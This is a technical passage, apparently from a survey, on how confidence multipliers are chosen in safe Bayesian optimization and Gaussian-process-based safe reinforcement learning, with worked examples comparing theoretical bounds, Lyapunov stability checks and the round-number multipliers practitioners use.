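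Leaving out the division by σₙ is dangerous because it can make the margin too small. The 2021 paper omits it from the printed formula, although the theorem allows any modeled noise variance above zero. In the example, the printed formula gives a multiplier of 1.26 instead of 4.26, and a margin of 0.125 at the measured option. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, a single measurement error exceeds that margin in about one run in five, while the guaranteed failure rate is 5 percent. Chowdhury and Gopalan's experiments have a similar problem because they set the modeled noise variance to R² but use a formula proved for a variance just above 1.

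### Comparing margins

The table evaluates the formulas after one trial at x = 0, with δ = 0.05 and R = 0.1. For the 2017 formula, it uses a modeled variance of exactly 1, which the theorem permits for this kernel. The 2021 formula and the thesis bound give the same value when σₙ² is 1 or less, so they share a row.

| Formula | σₙ² | β for B = 1 | β for B = 10 | σ(0) | Margin at x = 0, B = 1 | Margin at x = 1, B = 1 |
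|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.01 | 264 | 264 | 0.10 | 26 | 210 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 2021 and thesis | 0.01 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 3.39 |

Multipliers can't be compared without the noise variances that go with them. The 2017 formula has the smallest multiplier, but it needs a modeled noise variance a hundred times the real one, so the GP gives each measurement much less weight. The uncertainty at the measured option rises from 0.10 to 0.71, and if the trial returned 1, the prediction there is 0.50 instead of 0.99. Subtracting the margin leaves −0.42, so with a threshold of 0 even the option just measured fails the check. The thesis bound leaves 0.57, and the option passes.

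At x = 1 the order reverses, and the 2017 margin is about a third of the thesis margin. With a low modeled variance, N/σₙ is large, and the formula multiplies it by σ(x) even where the noise has little effect. Both margins there exceed 1, so neither improves on the assumption that |f(x)| ≤ 1.

With B = 10, the thesis bound gives a multiplier of 13.3. In this example, the GP-only rule certifies nothing once the multiplier exceeds 9.95.

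Adding data changes the thesis bound only slowly. Repeating the trial at x = 0 raises β from 4.26 to 4.36, and a second trial at x = 1 raises it to 4.84. The modeled variance is a free choice. By increasing it with the length of the run, at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness, Whitehouse and colleagues proved that GP-UCB's average shortfall from the best score shrinks to zero for Matérn kernels in general, which earlier analyses had not shown.

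### Bounds since 2024

The obvious way to reduce the waste far from the data is to stop multiplying σ(x) by the noise term. Fiedler and colleagues gave such a bound in 2021 as an alternative to their main result. Its margin is Bσ(x) plus a noise term proportional to the length of the weight list w(x), which shrinks toward zero away from the data. But the factor multiplying that length grows with the square root of the number of trials.

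*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) keeps the two parts separate and reduces that growth to a logarithm. It uses the noise statistics to bound Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ directly at each point of a fine grid, applies the union bound over the grid, and adds a small allowance for the gaps between grid points. The margin then has two multipliers, B for the unexplored part and another for the noise part, each applied to its own local quantity, instead of one multiplier applied to σ(x).

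They compared the average size of the uncertainty region on simulated data, with B = 5, δ = 0.001 and up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements. Their region was smaller than the thesis bound's in every setting, and the difference grew as the number of input dimensions rose from one to three. The 2021 alternative gave a region up to 7.5 percent smaller than theirs with few measurements, but a larger one with more. In a simulated control task, they counted the states in which the controller could find a certifiably safe action. The thesis bound certified the fewest states, and the two bounds with separate noise terms certified many more. With many measurements, the new bound certified the most, and its controller performed almost as well as one that knows the system perfectly.

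Teutsch and colleagues obtain these gains by treating the measured options as fixed in advance, as does the 2021 alternative. SafeOpt instead chooses each trial using earlier noisy results, so the weights w(x) depend on past noise and the weighted sum no longer has simple statistics. The proofs based on N allow for such choices. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Tor Lattimore that, when trials depend on earlier results, no general inequality of this kind can reduce the dependence on γ. The 2026 paper suggests using its time-uniform bounds for safe Bayesian optimization, but anyone who does so needs an argument that the trials' dependence on earlier results does not invalidate the bounds.

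Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the user knows only the variance of the noise, the noise multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points, and they acknowledge that it can become very large.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* handles unusual noise by simulation. The user needs a program that can draw samples from the noise distribution. Before each round the algorithm draws a batch of samples and takes the largest absolute value as a limit on that round's measurement error. With one unknown function and the paper's settings, the rule requires 71 samples in the first round and 171 in the two-hundredth. The multiplier is then

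β = ‖f‖ + √(λₘₐₓ/σₙ²) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²),

where ε̄ᵢ is the limit for round i, and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹, which is always below 1.

The method is flexible, but it treats errors as if they could all be near their limits at once. In the example, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the multiplier would be close to 30 after 100 trials. The thesis bound would give about 7 if those trials were spread over three length-scales. The paper's guarantee of eventual success requires β to grow slowly, and its evidence for this is one simulated robot experiment in which growth did not exceed √t. Even √t growth may be too fast, because the required number of trials rises with β²γ, and γ also grows. The probability guarantee is also weaker, because the 90 percent level used in the experiments applies to the noise limit in each round separately, not to the whole run.

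In a test with heavy-tailed noise that varied between options, the scenario method made no unsafe trials, while a standard algorithm did. But the standard algorithm's R was set to 0.00001, when the real noise had a scale of one fifth of the option's value. Its failure is therefore better evidence of the harm from a badly wrong R than of a flaw in the standard formula. The scenario method also assumes that the user knows the exact norm, which it needs for β and for extending the safe set to nearby options.

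Two other recent papers refine particular cases. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives an inequality that weights measurements by their variance. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) seeks the tightest bounds when the noise is bounded.

### How much slack is left when the norm is known?

In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues tested their main bound on 50 randomly generated functions of known norm. For each function, they repeated the learning process 10,000 times, with 50 noisy measurements each time. For the squared-exponential kernel, the average multiplier was 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. The bounds held in every repetition, although the guarantee at δ = 0.1 allows failure in up to a tenth of them, so there was plenty of slack for these functions. However, the guarantee has to cover the worst function in the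 class, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that a method for generating test functions may favor certain shapes and miss the hard ones.

A second test supports the warning. They drew functions from a kernel with length-scale 0.2 but gave the GP a length-scale of 0.5. For functions built from random bumps, the bounds never failed more often than δ. With a different construction for the same class, the bounds failed more often than δ for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001, so the slack does not reliably make up for a wrong kernel. Their corrected bound for a wrong kernel held every time, but it was at least ten times as wide.

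In the one-trial example it is possible to compute the slack exactly. Suppose the trial at x = 0 returned 1 and B = 1. The thesis bound allows for a measurement error of up to 0.327, so f(0) is at least 0.673. Among all functions of norm 1 or less that satisfy this, the lowest possible value at x is

0.673 k − 0.740 √(1 − k²), with k = exp(−x²/2).

This stays above 0 up to a distance of 0.78, the farthest that any rule with the same assumptions and noise limit can certify options. The table compares this limit with the thesis bound and with a margin that adds the norm and noise parts separately, as Teutsch and colleagues do.

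| Margin | Farthest safe option, B = 1 | Farthest safe option, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis bound, one multiplier | 0.21 | none |
| Separate norm and noise parts | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Exact worst case | 0.78 | 0.07 |

For B = 1, the single multiplier loses almost three quarters of the safe distance, and using a separate margin for the noise recovers most of it. For B = 10, the separate margin and the exact calculation both stop at 0.07. A function of norm 10 can have a slope of nearly 10, so it can fall from 0.673 to 0 over that distance. A better proof therefore would not let the search go farther from this one measurement. To go farther, the user would need grounds for a smaller B, which Fiedler and colleagues regard as the main practical obstacle.

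## How is the same margin used to keep a learning controller stable?

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate event. The quadrotor flies its one meter sideways, the run ends, and the next run starts afresh. But a robot that learns while it works starts each action in the state the last one left it in, and that state limits what it can do next. For example, a weak motor holding a pendulum upright can't push it back up once it tilts beyond a certain angle, so an action that does no harm in itself can make a fall unavoidable a few steps later. The learner therefore has to ensure that it can recover from the state each action leads to.

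### Finding the way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added this requirement to SafeOpt for systems with a finite number of states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given how each action moves the agent from state to state, but not the safety score of each state, which it models with a GP. The score must be at least h. The agent may visit a new state only if that state passes SafeOpt's Lipschitz test, lies one step from the current safe set, and has a route back to that set through states that pass the test.

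The agent then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the set, and measures the score there. With β from the 2010 formula, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also explored everything it could safely reach and return from, up to accuracy ε.

The experiment simulated a Mars rover on real height maps of a 120 by 70 meter area. The rover moved between one-meter squares and learned the heights by measuring them. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the threshold ruled out anything above 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP attempted no unsafe move and explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck with no safe move left. Without the safety test, it drove over the edge of a crater. A version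 that ignored expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment did not use the theoretical multiplier. Turchetta and colleagues explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent cautious, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of a "probability budget" for failure. They fixed β at 2, which made the multiplier √β about 1.41. This choice aims for safety in each round separately. If the score of a move is normally distributed around its prediction, a move that only just passes has about an 8 percent chance of breaking the 25-degree limit.

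However, the rover also had the protection of the gap between 25 and 30 degrees, which adds 11 centimeters of height per step, more than the assumed measurement error of 7.5 centimeters. The team had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. Success on one terrain with tuned settings is weak evidence that a multiplier of 1.41 is enough elsewhere.

### A quantity that must fall at every step

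A pendulum has infinitely many states, so no algorithm can list the safe ones and search for routes between them. Control engineers instead use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate, since friction reduces it until the system comes to rest.

Suppose the controller's next step makes v smaller from every state where v is at most some number c, except the target itself. A system that starts in this set of states can never leave it, because leaving would require v to rise above c. If the dynamics are continuous, the system also converges to the target, so the set is a region of attraction. An engineer can therefore check one step from each state in the set instead of following every path forever.

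Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined this check with a GP. From here on, f stands for the dynamics: f(x, u) is the next state when the system is in state x and takes action u. Part of f is a model that the engineer already has, and the GP learns the error of that model. For each pair of state and action, the GP gives a predicted next state μ(x, u) and an uncertainty σ(x, u), the sum of the standard deviations of the state's components. If β is valid, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction. Since v has a limited slope L_v, the value of v at the next state is at most v(μ) + L_vβσ. The check is therefore

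v(μ(x, u)) + L_vβσ(x, u) < v(x).

This is the margin from SafeOpt with one more factor. The threshold is now the current value v(x), which changes from state to state, and the next value of v has to stay below it. Near the target v(x) is small, so there is little room for a margin.

The check has to hold at every state in the region, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid of states and make the test stricter to cover the gaps. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Moving by τ changes v(x) by at most L_vτ. The action changes too, by at most L_πτ, where L_π limits the slope of the policy, the rule that picks an action for each state. With L_f as the slope limit of the dynamics, the next value of v then changes by at most L_vL_f(1 + L_π)τ. Each grid state must therefore satisfy

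v(μ) + L_vβσ < v(x) − L_Δτ, with L_Δ = L_vL_f(1 + L_π) + L_v.

The test now uses β, three slope limits and the grid distance, each of which has a single value for the whole range of states.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number x with its target at 0, and v(x) = |x|, so L_v = 1. (Because of the kink at 0, v doesn't meet the formal definition of a Lyapunov function, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.) Under the current policy, the GP predicts 0.8x as the next state, with σ(x) = 0.05x², so the model is accurate near the target and poor far from it. Without the grid allowance, the check is 0.8|x| + 0.05βx² < |x|, which holds when |x| is below 4/β.

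Suppose the known part of the dynamics is x + u and the policy is u = −0.2x. Then L_f = 1, L_π = 0.2 and L_Δ = 2.2, ignoring the slope of the unknown part. With τ = 0.01, the allowance to add is 0.022.

| β | Certified region, no grid allowance | Values of \|x\| that pass with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | \|x\| below 2 | 0.12 to 1.88 |
| 3 | \|x\| below 1.33 | 0.12 to 1.21 |
| 5 | \|x\| below 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
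| 10 | \|x\| below 0.4 | none |

States close to the target fail for every β, because v(x) there is smaller than the allowance. The theory therefore treats the initial policy's small safe region as passing from the start. At β = 10, the margin and the allowance together exceed the available room at every state, although either one alone would leave some states certified.

For any state to pass in this example, τ has to be below about 0.09/β. Raising β from 2 to 10 therefore makes the coarsest workable grid five times finer, with five times as many points in one dimension and 625 times as many in four. More data can compensate for a larger β. Where noise is the main source of uncertainty, σ is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of measurements, so multiplying β by five requires about 25 times as much data for the same region.

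The allowance is also eleven times as large as it needs to be. The predicted drop in v is 0.2|x|, which has a slope of 0.2, so an allowance of 0.002 would be enough. The formula gives more because it adds up worst-case slopes that never occur together. It covers an action that pushes in the same direction as the state, but here the action always pushes against the state.

### Exploring with a backup

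The learning algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to reduce the long-run cost of control, with a penalty wherever the stability check comes close to failing.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid state with v(x) ≤ c passes the check. These states form the certified region.
3. It looks at pairs of state and action in that region for which the upper bound on the next value of v is at most c, and picks the pair with the widest interval.
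4. It drives the system to that state, tries the action, measures the result and updates the GP.

An exploratory action has to meet a weaker condition than the policy does. It may raise v as long as the system lands inside the certified region, from which the policy will bring it back. In the example with β = 2, suppose the system is at x = 1 and an action has a predicted next state of 1.5 with σ = 0.1. The upper bound on the next state is then 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.7. The action moves the system away from the target, but it is allowed because 1.7 is inside the certified region, which ends at 2.

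The policy therefore also serves as the backup, taking over whenever exploration reaches the edge of the region. The algorithm certified it with the same GP and the same β, so it is not an independent safeguard. If the margin was too small when the algorithm drew the region, the recovery may fail along with the exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead uses a backup policy computed in advance, which intervenes only when necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues had objected that earlier methods of this type left it unclear how to find such a policy.

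### What the theorems promise

If β is valid and the slope limits are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies during the run lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy at that time. This holds for any well-calibrated model, not only a GP.

A further theorem covers exploration, assuming that the model error has a norm of at most B and that β comes from a version of the 2017 formula. With the same probability, no exploratory action takes the system out of the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, which grows with β²γ, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner. This learner starts from the same safe set and obeys the same safety rule, but can learn the next value of v to within ε at every pair it may try.

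The theorems assume that the user can supply a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is stable near the target, and that the system is deterministic and fully observable. The exploration theorem also assumes that the learner can get to any state in the certified region. In *ActSafe* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues object that this amounts to having a simulator that can start from any state, which a robot learning during operation doesn't have. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) lists similar drawbacks for this whole family of methods, and adds that GPs scale poorly to large data sets.

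In theory, the algorithm should pick the policy with the largest certified region, but nobody can solve that problem exactly. The steps above instead improve the policy first and then measure its region. If the region shrinks, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this practical version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

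### The pendulum experiment

The experiment used a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back once it tilts past a certain angle. The engineer's model was deliberately wrong. It was linear, gave the pendulum too little mass and left out friction, so the controller designed from it pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. A GP learned the model's errors, and the policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

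The Lyapunov function v is the estimated long-run cost of control from each state. When every state except the target has a positive cost, the remaining cost falls with each step, so it can serve as v without extra design work. Strictly, this requires costs that are not discounted over time.

Berkenkamp and colleagues call the theoretical intervals conservative and fix β at 2, instead of its theoretical value, so that the system learns from less data. They state that this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, "rather than jointly over the state space". They also replace the global slope limit of v with local ones.

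After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which can be computed in simulation. The new controller performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell. This shows that the method can work with β = 2, but it provides little evidence about how often β = 2 would fail, because the experiment covers one simulated system with only two state variables and does not compare other multipliers.

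### Local slopes cost nothing

The one-dimensional example shows why the method switches to local slope limits. If v(x) = x² replaces |x| and x ranges from −4 to 4, the steepest slope of v is 8. With β = 2, the margin is 8 × 2 × 0.05x² = 0.8x². The predicted next value of v is 0.64x², which leaves room for a margin of only 0.36x², so the check fails at every state.

Between the target and x, the slope is at most 2|x|. Using this smaller slope reduces the margin to 0.2|x|³, so the check passes for |x| below 1.8, close to the 2 in the first version of the example. The guarantee is unchanged because every possible next state lies within the range where the smaller slope is valid.

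This works because the user chose v and can compute its slope anywhere. The dynamics aren't known in that way, so a local β would have to come from data or from further assumptions about where the function is rough.

### One state or a whole path

With β = 2, and if the function is a random draw from the GP, the chance that v fails to fall at a state that only just passes is about 2.3 percent. But the region of attraction needs v to fall at every state, so the chance of a failure somewhere grows with the size of the region, as it does with the number of options in SafeOpt. A region ten length-scales wide in each of two dimensions has roughly 100 patches with nearly independent errors. If each patch held one state that only just passed, the chance of at least one failure would be about 90 percent. Most states pass by a wider margin, so the actual chance is lower, but it can be far above 2.3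 percent. Keeping the total chance at 5 percent over 100 independent patches requires a β of about 3.3, which shrinks the certified region in the example from 2 to 1.2.

Correlation between errors makes failure rarer but more harmful. In the extreme case, where the errors at all states move together, the chance of a failure anywhere on one side of the target stays at 2.3 percent, but a failure persists once it occurs. Suppose the true next state in the example is always three standard deviations above its prediction, or 0.8x + 0.15x². A system that starts at 1.5, well inside the region that β = 2 certifies, moves to 1.54, 1.58 and 1.64, and leaves the region on the seventh step. If the errors were independent at each step, an error of the same size would still take the system from 1.5 to 1.54, but the expected next state would be 1.23.

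Real paths can come close to the correlated case, because a controller that approaches its target in small steps visits many states within one length-scale, where the errors are nearly equal. A failed bound in SafeOpt can lead to one unsafe trial, but with a learning controller it can push the system in the same direction at every step.

Updating the GP during the run helps because a persistent error shows up in the first measurement, which raises the prediction for neighboring states. An unexpectedly large error does not widen the margin, though.

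### Later methods

Work since 2017 has kept the margin in its theorems and has often replaced it in experiments.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the return requirement of SafeMDP to vehicles that move continuously. It assumes known dynamics and an unknown constraint, such as the location of obstacles. The vehicle may drive to a place only if the lower confidence bound on the constraint stays at or above zero along the whole path there and back to a known safe set. β comes from the theoretical formula, so the guarantee covers all states and times jointly. Because the dynamics are known, errors cannot build up along the path as they did in the example.

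Their algorithm may measure at any reachable place where the interval is wider than ε, while SafeMDP always goes to the most uncertain candidate, however far away it is. Their bound on the number of measurements also no longer grows with the number of states.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, learns the dynamics and counts an episode as safe if its expected total cost, for example from collisions, stays below a limit. The theory allows only policies that would meet this limit under every dynamics model within βσ of the prediction. With a valid β, every episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows with β⁴γ, so raising β from 2 to 10 multiplies it by at least 625, compared with 25 for SafeOpt's theorem.

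ActSafe's GP experiments do not use β. The planner simulates a batch of trajectories, drawing each next state from a normal distribution with the GP's prediction as its mean and the GP's standard deviation, and takes the highest cost in the batch as the worst case. On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning but ended with a lower reward than a version that planned with the prediction alone, which did incur safety costs. For tasks with camera images, a group of neural networks replaces the GP, and the planner adds λσ to the cost, where λ is a setting the user tunes.

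*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 30 samples to match ActSafe. The largest of 30 normal draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so for a single step this sampling acts much like a confidence multiplier of β = 2.

The margin from sampled trajectories is weaker over many steps, because each step gets a fresh error and the errors partly cancel. If errors simply add up over 25 steps with the same σ, the worst of 30 trajectories has a total error of about 10σ. A real model error of 1σ in the same direction at every step, which is common, adds up to 25σ. A stabilizing controller would reduce both totals, but the sampled trajectories would still understate the persistent error.

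Vignola and colleagues avoid this in their theory by drawing a set of complete dynamics models from the GP before learning starts, so each model's error is consistent along the path. They clip each model to the band of width βσ after every episode and accept only policies that meet the cost limit in all the models.

The guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to lie close to the true dynamics. With B = 3, two state variables and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 24,000 samples, even before accounting for the term for how close the match must be, while the experiments used 30.

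They also compared drawing whole functions with drawing independent errors at each step, using the same two tasks as ActSafe and five runs each. Independent errors and functions drawn before learning led to no violations, while functions redrawn after each episode led to small violations on the cart task. The main experiments used independent errors, which the theory does not cover. There was no sign that persistent errors did harm on these tasks, but five runs would easily miss rare failures. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

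Other recent papers treat the theoretical β as optional. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) offers a scheduled β for the guarantee and a fixed β as a practical relaxation, citing earlier work in support.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, replace βσ(x) with a margin computed from the model's recent prediction errors. They approximate the GP to save computing time, and they warn that such approximations usually underestimate uncertainty. A β that is right for the exact GP would then give too narrow a margin. Their margin adapts over time, but at any given moment it is the same for every state, whether familiar or never visited.

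## Which multipliers do practitioners use, and how do they choose them?

In practice, practitioners usually set β by hand to a small round number. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a rule of thumb instead of a valid bound. People have used these methods to tune quadrotors, robot arms, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation.

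Their examples are 2 for the quadrotor and for SafeMDP's simulated rover, 3 for papers by Helwa and co-authors (2019) and Baumann and co-authors (2021), and 4 for a robot arm. Two of these need correcting. The rover's multiplier was 1.41, because its β of 2 is under a square root. The 4 applies to only one simulated task, and *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) used 3 for a second simulation and for the real arm.

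Other values come from software and benchmarks. The public SafeOpt library for Python uses a multiplier of 3 by default, according to its PyPI page, *Safe Bayesian optimization*. It also leaves out the Lipschitz constant by default, so users who keep both defaults get the GP-only rule. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, compared four GP methods with evolutionary algorithms and set β to 2 for all four. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned the six controller gains of an electric motor but do not report the multiplier they used.

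| Year | System | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Quadrotor, two gains | 2 |
| 2016 | Simulated Mars rover | 1.41 |
| 2017 | Simulated pendulum with a Lyapunov function | 2 |
| 2019 | Robot control (Helwa) | 3 |
| 2021 | Robot learning with a backup controller (Baumann) | 3 |
| 2022 | Benchmark on two test functions | 2 |
| 2023 | Simulated robot arm, reaching a position | 4 |
| 2023 | Simulated and real robot arm, following a path | 3 |
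| 2024 | Electric motor, six gains | not reported |
| – | Default of the public SafeOpt library | 3 |

### What a round number promises

In the quadrotor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues introduce β as the number that sets the user's desired confidence interval, and they choose 2 without explaining why. In their 2021 paper, they prove their theorem with a theoretical multiplier but draw their illustration with a band of two standard deviations. The implied reason is that this band covers about 95 percent of a normal distribution.

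That reason is weak if the bounds have to hold at every option, but a version of it works better for safety alone. Suppose f is a random draw from the GP, with the right kernel and noise level. The algorithm picks each trial using only the data so far, so if the option passed the GP-only rule, the chance that it is unsafe is at most the chance that a normal random variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean. The chance of any unsafe trial in the run is at most that probability times the number of trials, however many options the algorithm never tries.

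| β | Highest chance that a given trial is unsafe | Trials that fit within a total risk of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 percent | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13 percent | 37 |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | about 1,580 |

On this reading, a multiplier of 3 is sensible for a run of 30 trials, and 4 is ample for 200. A multiplier of 2 is hard to defend unless most trials clear the safety threshold comfortably. They may well do so, since many trials refine the best option rather than test the edge of the safe set. With several safety requirements, the risks add up. All of this depends on the GP being right, especially its prior variance.

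Habit also influences the choice. Kim and colleagues describe most of their settings as the standard ones from the original papers. They searched a grid of 250,000 options in up to 100 trials. If the test functions had been random draws from the GP, the formula from Srinivas and colleagues that covers every option would have given a multiplier of 5.6 for the first trial and 7.1 for the hundredth, at δ = 0.05.

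### Dividing by five

The best-documented reduction of a theoretical multiplier comes from a search with no safety threshold. Srinivas and colleagues divided β² by five in their simulations, a factor they chose by cross-validation, which compares candidate values by how well they do on test problems. With their 1,000 options, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.1, the formula's multiplier β rises from 4.4 to 6.9 over the run. After the division, it rises from 2.0 to 3.1, close to the range that safe methods later adopted.

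Berk, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Randomised Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound for Bayesian Optimisation*, also argue that the theoretical value of the multiplier in GP-UCB is far larger than needed and makes the search explore too much. Their method draws β² at random in each round from a distribution that the user can shift up or down. The best setting varied between test functions. On a two-dimensional function, a high setting found a best value of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a low one, but on a five-dimensional function the low setting reached 92 and the high one only 43.

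Such tuning does no harm in ordinary optimization beyond some wasted trials, because β only determines where to look next. The search tries too many unpromising options if β is too large and gets stuck at a local optimum if it is too small. Both mistakes lower the final score, so cross-validation can balance them.

In a safe search, β also determines what the algorithm may try. A value that is too large still slows progress, while one that is too small may cause an accident. Until it does, the run looks better than the others because the algorithm has more options. Anyone who judges β by the speed of the search will therefore keep lowering it until an accident happens. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that a hard safety requirement rules out a tuning phase, since β is itself the main safety mechanism.

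The objection is weaker where failures do little harm. In such cases, as when a robot's crash spoils a run without damaging anything, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms designed to learn from crashes. Kim and colleagues define a "safety budget" as the number of unsafe trials a user can accept. It may be zero, or slightly more if there are a few spare test kits. With a budget of three kits, a user could at least find out that a multiplier is too low.

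Practitioners can also tune in a simulator to avoid accidents. Sukhija and colleagues used one to find a workable range for β and the kernel settings, then fixed β and adjusted the remaining settings in controlled experiments on the real arm. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and the margin could still change after β was fixed because the remaining settings affect σ(x).

### A second way to set the multiplier

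The prior variance, k(x, x), has been 1 in the examples so far. Suppose a user multiplies the whole kernel by c² and the noise variance by c² as well. The prediction becomes

c²k(x)ᵀ (c²K + c²σₙ²I)⁻¹ y = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y = μ(x),

because the factors cancel. The variance becomes

c²k(x, x) − c²k(x)ᵀ (c²K + c²σₙ²I)⁻¹ c²k(x) = c²σ²(x),

because one factor is left over. The predictions stay the same and every standard deviation grows by c. The margin is then βcσ(x), exactly as if the user had kept the old kernel and multiplied β by c.

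The one-trial example shows how easily this can hide a choice. As before, the trial at x = 0 returns 1 and the threshold is 0. The last column gives how far from the trial the GP-only rule certifies options as safe.

| Change | β | Prior standard deviation | σₙ | Length-scale | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Larger β | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Larger prior and noise | 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.31 |
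| Larger prior only | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Shorter length-scale | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Four of these searches are about equally cautious, and a paper would report three of them as "β = 2". The multipliers in the table of practice can therefore be compared only if the prior variances, relative to the size of the scores, are also known. Software that re-estimates the prior variance after each trial in effect resets the multiplier too.

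Away from the data, raising the prior variance alone has nearly the same effect as raising β. At a measured option, a larger β still widens the margin, but a larger prior variance does not, because the noise level determines σ(x) there and keeps it at 0.10.

The theoretical formulas don't have this problem. Multiplying the kernel by c² divides the norm of any given function by c, as in the norm formula that Wang and colleagues use for weighted kernels, so B in the thesis bound shrinks by c. If σₙ is scaled by c as well, R/σₙ also shrinks by c, and the determinant stays the same because it depends only on K/σₙ². The computed β therefore falls by c while σ(x) grows by c, which leaves the margin unchanged. A β fixed at 3 doesn't adjust, so the user has to get the prior variance right.

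### The length-scale

The length-scale also changes the margin, but by different amounts at different points. With trials at x = 0 and x = 1, shortening the length-scale from 1 to 0.67 doubles σ(0.5) from 0.19 to 0.38. The standard deviation hardly changes at the two measured options, where noise determines it, or at x = 3, where it is already near its prior value. No single β can reproduce this effect, because β scales the standard deviation by the same factor everywhere. Changing the length-scale also changes the predictions.

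A larger β cannot always make up for a length-scale that is too long. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the class for one squared-exponential kernel but not to the class for another with a different length-scale. On a continuous range of options, its norm under the second kernel is then infinite, so no finite bound B covers it.

In practice, engineers set these numbers from experience. Each of the quadrotor's gains could vary over a range of 0.7. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length-scale of 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to make a large difference to the flight. They set the prior standard deviation to 5 percent of the starting controller's performance and the noise to 10 percent. The noise figure mostly reflects small differences in where the quadrotor began each flight, because the camera system measured its motion accurately.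 They advise choosing larger variances and shorter length-scales when in doubt, even though the search will then need more flights.

The published settings are probably not exactly the ones used in the real flights. The threshold allowed a drop of about 5 percent from the starting performance, so the starting controller cleared it by one prior standard deviation. With no data, the GP's prediction equaled the threshold. One flight that returned exactly the starting performance would raise the prediction by only 0.2 prior standard deviations and leave an uncertainty of 0.89. With β = 2, the starting controller would then fail the safety check, and it would need 20 such flights to pass. Yet the real search covered the safe region in 30 flights.

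Wang and colleagues chose their simulation settings by hand and kept them fixed over 100 runs. Their kernel is a weighted sum of kernels for single gains, pairs of gains, triples, and so on. With six gains, the sum has 63 terms. If each term had a variance of 1, the total prior variance would be 63, and the prior standard deviation would be almost eight times that of a single term. With β fixed, including more interactions between gains can therefore widen the margin by a large factor, unless the user scales down the weights.

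### The case for picking by hand

Practitioners can argue that the theoretical multipliers often prevent the search from starting, so the practical alternative to β = 3 is tuning the gains by hand. Hand tuning has no formal safety margin. Sukhija and colleagues describe it as tedious and slow for robot arms, and there is no reason to think it is free of accidents.

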